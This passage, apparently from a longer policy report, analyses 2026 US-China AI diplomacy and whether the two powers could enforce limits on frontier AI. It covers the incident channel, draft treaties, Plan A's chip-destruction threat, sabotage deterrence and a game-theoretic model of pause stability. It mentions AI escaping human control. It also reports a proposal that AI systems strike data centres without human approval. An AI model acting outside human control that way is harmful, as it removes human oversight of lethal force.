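| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two passages match so closely that the governments must have negotiated the wording together. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not a separate category of more advanced systems. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the name. The Chinese government, however, kept writing "AI". This is a smaller disagreement than the one over Resolution 2118, when Kerry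 and Lavrov gave opposite accounts of what would follow a violation. The AI texts left less to dispute because they only required the two sides to set up the channel and hold the talks.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

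Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or any agreement on military AI.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview, he said that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. That would be a much weaker promise, because a commander could approve an operation and leave AI to choose the targets. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding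 would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the talks should cover next, still described the session as scheduled for that month. By early December no report of a meeting was readily available. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the session. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

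### What kind of commitments these are

Governments can cooperate on a dangerous technology by talking about it, notifying each other of incidents, limiting what they do, verifying compliance with the limits, or penalising violations. The table sorts American and Chinese steps on AI into these five categories.

| Type | Steps so far |
|---|---|
| Talking | Geneva, May 2024; the trade-talks session, September 2026; the AI Dialogue and the planned exchange of testing methods |
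| Notifying | The incident channel, agreed in September 2026 |
| Limiting | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, November 2024; human involvement in major military action, November 2026, by the American account |
| Verifying | None |
| Enforcing | None |

The two limits apply to how armed forces use AI. They would not slow the development of more capable models or prevent companies from releasing them. They would also be very hard to check, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer or a program made a decision. Each government has to trust the other or assume that it also fears losing control of its weapons.

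The incident channel is the most practical step, but its rules are unpublished or do not yet exist. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. Officials had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

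The Chinese side seems to have wanted to settle these questions in November. A person involved in China's negotiations told the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian that there had been too little time in September to deal with specifics. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggested agreeing on how to grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to bring in more countries. It also proposed some consequence for a government that fails to report. That would be the first element of enforcement, but the article was not an official Chinese position.

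Even with clear rules, a government might hesitate to use the channel, because reporting that a model had escaped control would reveal something about its laboratories' abilities and admit an embarrassing failure. The channel also depends on companies promptly telling their own government about such incidents.

### What each government says about binding rules

Trump has repeatedly resisted new restrictions on AI. When Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September, Trump opposed curbs on it, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen he rejected global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). His administration has still been willing to discuss risks and exchange warnings, neither of which requires American companies to change what they build.

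Xi sounds more favourable to rules, but in Shenzhen he asked for "communication and coordination", which does not commit China to a binding limit. Because China is trying to catch up with the United States, restrictions on the most advanced models would at first fall mainly on American companies, so Beijing risks less by speaking in favour of them. A better test of its willingness to be bound would be whether it accepted a limit that its own laboratories were about to reach.

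At the United Nations, the two governments supported each other's non-binding resolutions in 2024. In March the General Assembly adopted an American text on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese text on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which the United States co-sponsored. The American position hardened under Trump, and in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. China still favours a role for the UN. The governments therefore disagree about both where rules should be made and how strict they should be, which helps explain why their recent steps have been bilateral.

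### A shared interest in stopping others

In Syria and Iran, the great powers restricted other countries' weapons. The closest equivalent for AI would be a joint effort to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups.

Experts in both countries see a common interest in this. According to a text from CISS, Tsinghua University's international security centre in Beijing, AI could give small groups biological capabilities that once only advanced state laboratories had, which would benefit neither country. An expert quoted by China Daily proposed confining cooperation to shared risks such as cybercrime and attacks by non-state actors. Before the May summit, analysts said Trump and Xi both had reason to fear AI-designed bioweapons, according to Malay Mail.

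The governments do not appear to have turned this interest into a joint commitment, and their September passages on AI do not mention non-state groups. They were more specific about Iran. According to the Chinese list of results, Trump and Xi agreed that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. But they did not agree on how to enforce this, and China had vetoed the renewal of the UN sanctions experts' mandate eight days earlier.

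A policy on non-state groups would also differ from the Iranian case because the American and Chinese governments would have to restrain their own industries. The groups would most likely get dangerous AI from models that American or Chinese companies had built.

### A foundation, or only a hotline?

Some specialists think regular contact is valuable in itself. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency forces them to. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating, although the summit produced no major breakthrough.

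The Cold War offers them some support. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. But both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments, so the hotline may not have led to the test ban.

Others expect less from the talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, predicted before the September session that the officials would at most agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Brookings warns that the two sides could again send the wrong people. According to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials support the talks because they expect to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.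 That may worry Beijing, and if Chinese officials expect this too, they have reason to say little.

The results so far support the sceptics, since two and a half years of intermittent diplomacy have produced no limit on AI development and no channel that is publicly known to work. The case that these talks are a foundation for agreement rests on smaller changes. China now discusses the risk of losing control of AI, which it dismissed in 2024, and the two countries' leaders discussed AI safety in Shenzhen three days after the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Talks can survive such a dispute because they require little of either country, but an agreement that required either one to hold back its AI laboratories might not.

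## Could the United States and China jointly enforce rules on AI?

Together, the United States and China could probably keep the most dangerous AI from many other states, because they influence most of the world's supply of advanced chips. Enforcing rules on each other would be much harder. The table compares AI with the Syrian and Iranian cases on six conditions that affected joint enforcement.

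| Condition | Syria | Iran | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak target | A government fighting a civil war | A regional power open to sanctions | Most other states and armed groups, but not the United States or China |
| A patron with leverage | Russia | Russia and China, in part | The two powers over states that need their chips; nobody over the two powers |
| Physical items to count | About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals | Centrifuges and uranium | Chips and data centres, but not copies of models |
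| A credible outside option | American air strikes | American and European sanctions; possible strikes | Chip controls and sabotage, both open to retaliation |
| Side payments | No clear one | Sanctions relief for Russian companies in 2010 | Chips and access to AI, though more chips would also help a cheat |
| Exemption of the enforcers | Yes, in practice | Yes, for the five nuclear powers | Possible for rules on others, but not for limits on frontier AI |

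The first two entries depend on who has to obey the rule. A rule against armed groups using AI to make pathogens would target weak actors, while a limit on the most capable models would fall on the United States and China, the two strongest states in the field, whose companies build most frontier AI. Russia could press Assad because it armed and protected him, but neither the United States nor China depends on anyone in that way.

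Inspectors could count chips much as they count centrifuges, because chips are expensive and developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model. A trained model, however, is a file that a thief can copy, so inspectors could account for every chip and still miss a stolen model.

Either country can act alone against the other by withholding chips or materials, or by sabotaging data centres, but the other can retaliate in kind, which Assad could not. The two countries also have more to offer in return for agreement than the powers had in 2013. But the most valuable offer, advanced chips for China, would leave the United States less time to respond if China cheated.

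The last condition matters most. The United States and Russia disarmed Syria when both were behind schedule in destroying their own chemical weapons. The United States and China could likewise deny others AI that they keep for themselves. But exempting themselves would defeat a rule meant to stop anyone from losing control of AI, because the danger would come from their own laboratories.

### Keeping dangerous AI from other states and armed groups

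A halt that only the two powers observed would not last. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect the next closest country to catch up, probably in a couple of years. (Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks.) They propose export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, backed by sanctions and visa bans. States that join would be offered security and access to computing for permitted uses. Few states could build frontier AI on their own, so the two powers would have few to coerce. Coe and Vaynman expect great-power collusion to be worthwhile under that condition.

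The American and Chinese governments have leverage over AI because only a few companies, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to a proposal for a US–China slowdown in AI, argues that the two governments could order these companies to supply only licensed customers and send auditors to check that they comply. The governments could trace most existing chips through sales records, and the largest data centres use too much electricity to hide. The post cites an estimate that the governments would find 98.5 per cent of all AI chips.

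Most AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the slowdown plan treats Taiwan as a side issue when it is central. Taiwan's disputed status is a problem for any joint control of chips, because Washington and Beijing would have to supervise factories together on an island they might fight over.

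Control over chips also becomes less effective as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 of the same chips in five years.

This leverage is weakest over open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese companies publish many of the leading ones, and American companies publish some too. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Both exceed the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for new models. Their draft would restrict further training of existing models, but no government can recall copies that people have already downloaded. An armed group needs far fewer chips to run such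 a model than the developer needed to train it.

Russia could help disarm Assad without changing what its own companies sold. To stop the release of dangerous open-weight models that armed groups could use, Beijing would have to restrict Chinese developers, which use free models to win users abroad, and Washington would have to restrict American ones. The two governments might still agree to test models before release and withhold only those that could, for example, help make a biological weapon. Their planned exchange of testing methods could lead to such a rule. If one government broke it, though, the other could penalise it but could not undo the release.

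### A treaty run by the two powers it binds

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. States would also have to ban research that makes general AI more capable or chips harder to track. The halt could last for decades. The drafters concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

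An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the treaty. It would decide by consensus, and each member could veto the technical staff's decisions. This would make the treaty stricter on training runs, because either country's inspectors could stop a run by withholding approval. The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran worked similarly, since the sanctions returned unless the Security Council agreed to keep them lifted.

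A surprise inspection of a suspected site would need the Council's consensus, and so, apparently, would a finding that someone broke the treaty. The articles on the Council, inspections and disputes make no exception for a member under suspicion. If the United States or China cheated, it could therefore block both, a power Syria did not have over the OPCW's inspectors.

The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and on what the draft calls Protective Actions. If any party has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, it may act alone, as a last resort, through cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. The other parties promise not to retaliate against measured action, but a government that had already broken the central ban would have little reason to keep that promise. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but the country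 that took it could block any criticism. The treaty would therefore leave enforcement between the two leading powers to unilateral force.

### Plan A and the threat to destroy chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. It calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. They declare their chips, admit each other's inspectors and publish what their research data centres are doing. Each regulates its own companies. AI keeps improving until the pause, and the number of data centres grows throughout. The project puts the chance of something like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author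 returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader.

A country could cheat by hiding chips. Kokotajlo's team considered a scenario in which China uses smuggled chips to run a secret project beneath a hydroelectric power station. They concluded that the one or two per cent of chips that inspectors might miss would be too few to beat the declared projects. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team estimates that such an effort would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

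This depends on counting nearly all the others. Friedman points out that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary verification systems do not exist, and core work on them is late or has not started. In the scenario, these systems go from early prototypes to worldwide use in about three years.

A country could also openly defy the agreement at its declared data centres. Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the other's new chips. The chips might stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. The United States might also build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could seize them, while China built its own in Canada. Kokotajlo thinks destroying chips in Mongolia or Canada would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at Virginia.

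Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that either government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking first. Under Plan A, the same fear could stop a country from punishing a violation, because it would lose its own chips in return. By then those chips would run much of its economy, and a lasting penalty would also have to destroy the factories that could replace them. China would have a further reason to hold back, because each country would keep some chips in storage beyond the other's reach, and the United States would have far more of them. Destroying both countries' exposed chips and factories would therefore cut China's computing power from about half of America's to a tenth.

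If nobody carried out the threat, the world could be in more danger than it would have been without a deal. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. In 2033 the burst would be about 25 times faster, so progress that would once have taken a year could take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster, and the same progress could take less than a day.

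Kokotajlo replies that the penalty should be very costly, so that nobody uses it in a tariff dispute. He accepts that other governments might let a country go ahead if they thought its plans were probably safe, but he considers even that better than the present race. He is also sympathetic to Forethought's alternative of banning new data centres and letting software improve slowly, though he objects that a government can destroy chips but not people's knowledge of an algorithm.

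His reply implies that the threat could deter a violation so frightening that the rival would wreck its own economy to stop it, but not the smaller violations that might lead up to one. Forethought suggests programming AI systems to bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. That would remove doubt about whether a government would follow through, but it would also contradict the understanding on human involvement in major military operations that Bessent says Trump and Xi reached in November 2026.

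### How growing computing power shortens an agreement

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two countries would keep to a pause on AI while their computing power kept growing. In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it stop improving their AI for 36 months, while computing power doubles every six months. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to overtake the paused leader, because it has fewer ideas left to borrow as it gets close. If it cheats after two years of compliance, it needs only 5.7 months, although neither country's AI has improved. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart its own work within that time.

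Let C be a country's payoff from mutual restraint, N its payoff from racing without an agreement, and B its payoff from cheating without being stopped. Monitoring produces m findings per month on average, so a cheat escapes notice for w months with probability e^(−mw). If the other side catches it, both go back to racing. A country will therefore comply if

N + (B − N)e^(−mw) ≤ C, which means m ≥ ln[(B − N)/(C − N)] / w.

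The shorter the window w, the more monitoring m the two countries need. But neither will spend more on monitoring than it gains from restraint, C − N. If each unit of monitoring costs k, then m can be at most (C − N)/k.

Gan sets C = 2.5, N = 1, B = 3.2 and k = 27. With these values, the minimum is 0.383/w and the maximum is 0.0556, so an agreement needs a window, w, of at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Monitoring needed | Payoff after paying for it (racing pays 1) | Can cooperation hold? |
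|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.4 months is enough and cooperation holds through month 31.8. After that, the model no longer applies because the rest of the pause is shorter than the time a cheat would need. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a window of 13.8 months, which is longer than the one they have on the first day, so no agreement can start.

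These dates are only illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence. The model also assumes that the follower takes 12 months to respond to a cheating leader, that the leader can restart at once, and that findings are always true and public. It treats being overtaken as a defeat in itself, though in the simulation a leader that waited out the whole pause would still reach expert-level AI first. The monitoring cost excludes the military risk of admitting inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Even when cooperation is possible in the model, a race remains a stable outcome.

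Changing these numbers affects the dates more than the general result, which is that the window for cooperation shrinks as computing power grows. If restarting takes two months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement can start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. If both countries verifiably do the same safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5.

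In Gan's model, the penalty for cheating is a return to the race, a threat that becomes less credible the more both governments fear a race. Gan also tested a much more dangerous scenario, in which racing from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leader then prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating, so its threat to race is not credible at first. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation holds only from then until month 10.4.

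Plan A's pause would last five years, and the plan deliberately lets other countries catch up with the leader, which shortens the window further. But publishing research activity as it happens could make monitoring cheap, and the project expects verification equipment to add only 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. Destroying the new chips would also remove the computing power that had shortened the window, but only if a government were willing to destroy them.

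### What could replace the threat of force

Export controls are the mildest substitute for the threatened strikes that pushed Russia to cooperate in 2013, and the United States already restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. They would work better against third states than against China, which makes its own chips and can restrict the rare earths that American industry needs. They also work slowly, because they limit access to new chips but don't stop those already in use.

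Gan's figures suggest that chip controls might delay a follower only slightly. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for such controls, lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the flow of ideas from the leader lengthens it to 14.9 months, so better security at American laboratories might cause a longer delay.

Existing controls also lack what Moran, Bowen and Knopf call assurance, because they hurt China whether or not it accepts limits on AI. Washington could gain leverage by offering to relax them if China complies. But a follower with more chips could cheat faster. In the model, cooperation ends at month 8 instead of month 18.9 when the follower has roughly twice as much research capacity of its own and borrows less from the leader.

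Sabotage is closer to the 2013 threat against Syria. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which countries keep AI weak by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version of this in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government would begin by launching cyberattacks or corrupting a rival's model, and might go as far as destroying data centres or chip factories. Barnett and Scher cite precedents including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes.

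Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea had few. China and the United States could each answer an attack on their data centres with nuclear weapons. In Voeten's terms, Washington would have lost support and legitimacy by acting alone against Syria, but if it acted alone against China, it might lose cities. A threat to attack a rival's data centres is believable only if a government fears the rival's AI more than it fears war. Supporters of deterrence can reply that a rival's superintelligence might justify that fear. But the fear would be greatest when the rival was close to building it, and outsiders would find it hard to judge how close the rival was.

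Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect deterrence through threats of sabotage to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms keep changing what a country would have to destroy. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and escalation becomes plausible if the rivals never reduce their threats. They add that a race would raise the risk of escalation too, and that deterrence could at least buy time for safety research. Even so, sabotage cannot replace cooperation. Disarming Syria depended on help from Syrian officials, and a country under cyberattack has a strong reason to hide its laboratories.

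### The case for comparable unity

The United States and Russia worked together to remove Assad's sarin even though it did not directly threaten either of them. Superintelligence could endanger the countries that build it as much as any other, so the United States and China should have a stronger common interest than the United States and Russia had in Syria. Only two governments would have to agree at first, and they could use their control of the chip supply to bring in other countries. Astral Codex Ten adds that China is behind in AI and would gain from an enforced agreement that kept the two countries level.

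Countries that face a common danger may still judge it differently. All six powers opposed an Iranian bomb, but they argued for years over how much enrichment to allow and later split over whether UN sanctions were still in force. Disputes over AI could be harder to settle, because nobody can measure the danger of a new model as inspectors measure enriched uranium. Kokotajlo imagines a future American president who trusts new safety research and goes ahead despite other governments' doubts about it.

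A deal that leaves the two countries level in AI may appeal to China but put off Americans. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, wants the US government to tighten chip controls so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028. Forethought is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, but worries that the plan would let China catch up and leave China better placed to win if the deal collapsed.

### The case against it

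A US–China agreement on AI might require each country to open its most valuable industry to the other's inspectors and give the other the means to destroy that industry. Cooperation on Syria and Iran required neither of any great power. The available penalties (attacking the rival, destroying both countries' chips, or resuming the AI race) would all hurt the country that imposed them. If one country betrayed the other, no third power could make up for it, as Jervis warned of any pair of great powers.

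The best reply is that rivals can keep an agreement without joint punishment, as the United States and Russia did under New START for about twelve years, until Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States and China could also start with measures short of a halt. Scher and colleagues describe a staged version of their treaty that begins with confidence-building and transparency.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He suggests that the leading companies use no more than 20 per cent of their computing power for research and training, compared with perhaps half today. He roughly estimates that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He doubts that China would gain much, because it takes so many of its ideas from American laboratories. Gan's scenario implies that 81 per cent of the follower's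 initial progress comes from the leader, but that figure comes from a model and nobody has measured it.

New START is only a partial precedent, because each side had so many warheads that a few months of cheating would have changed little. A few months of cheating on an AI agreement might decide the outcome, and the other government might discover it too late to respond. Reciprocity is therefore more promising for early limits, such as testing before release or a cap on research computing, than for a long pause just short of superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten treats New START and the JCPOA as warnings that agreements between rivals eventually lapse, and concludes that a slowdown should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.
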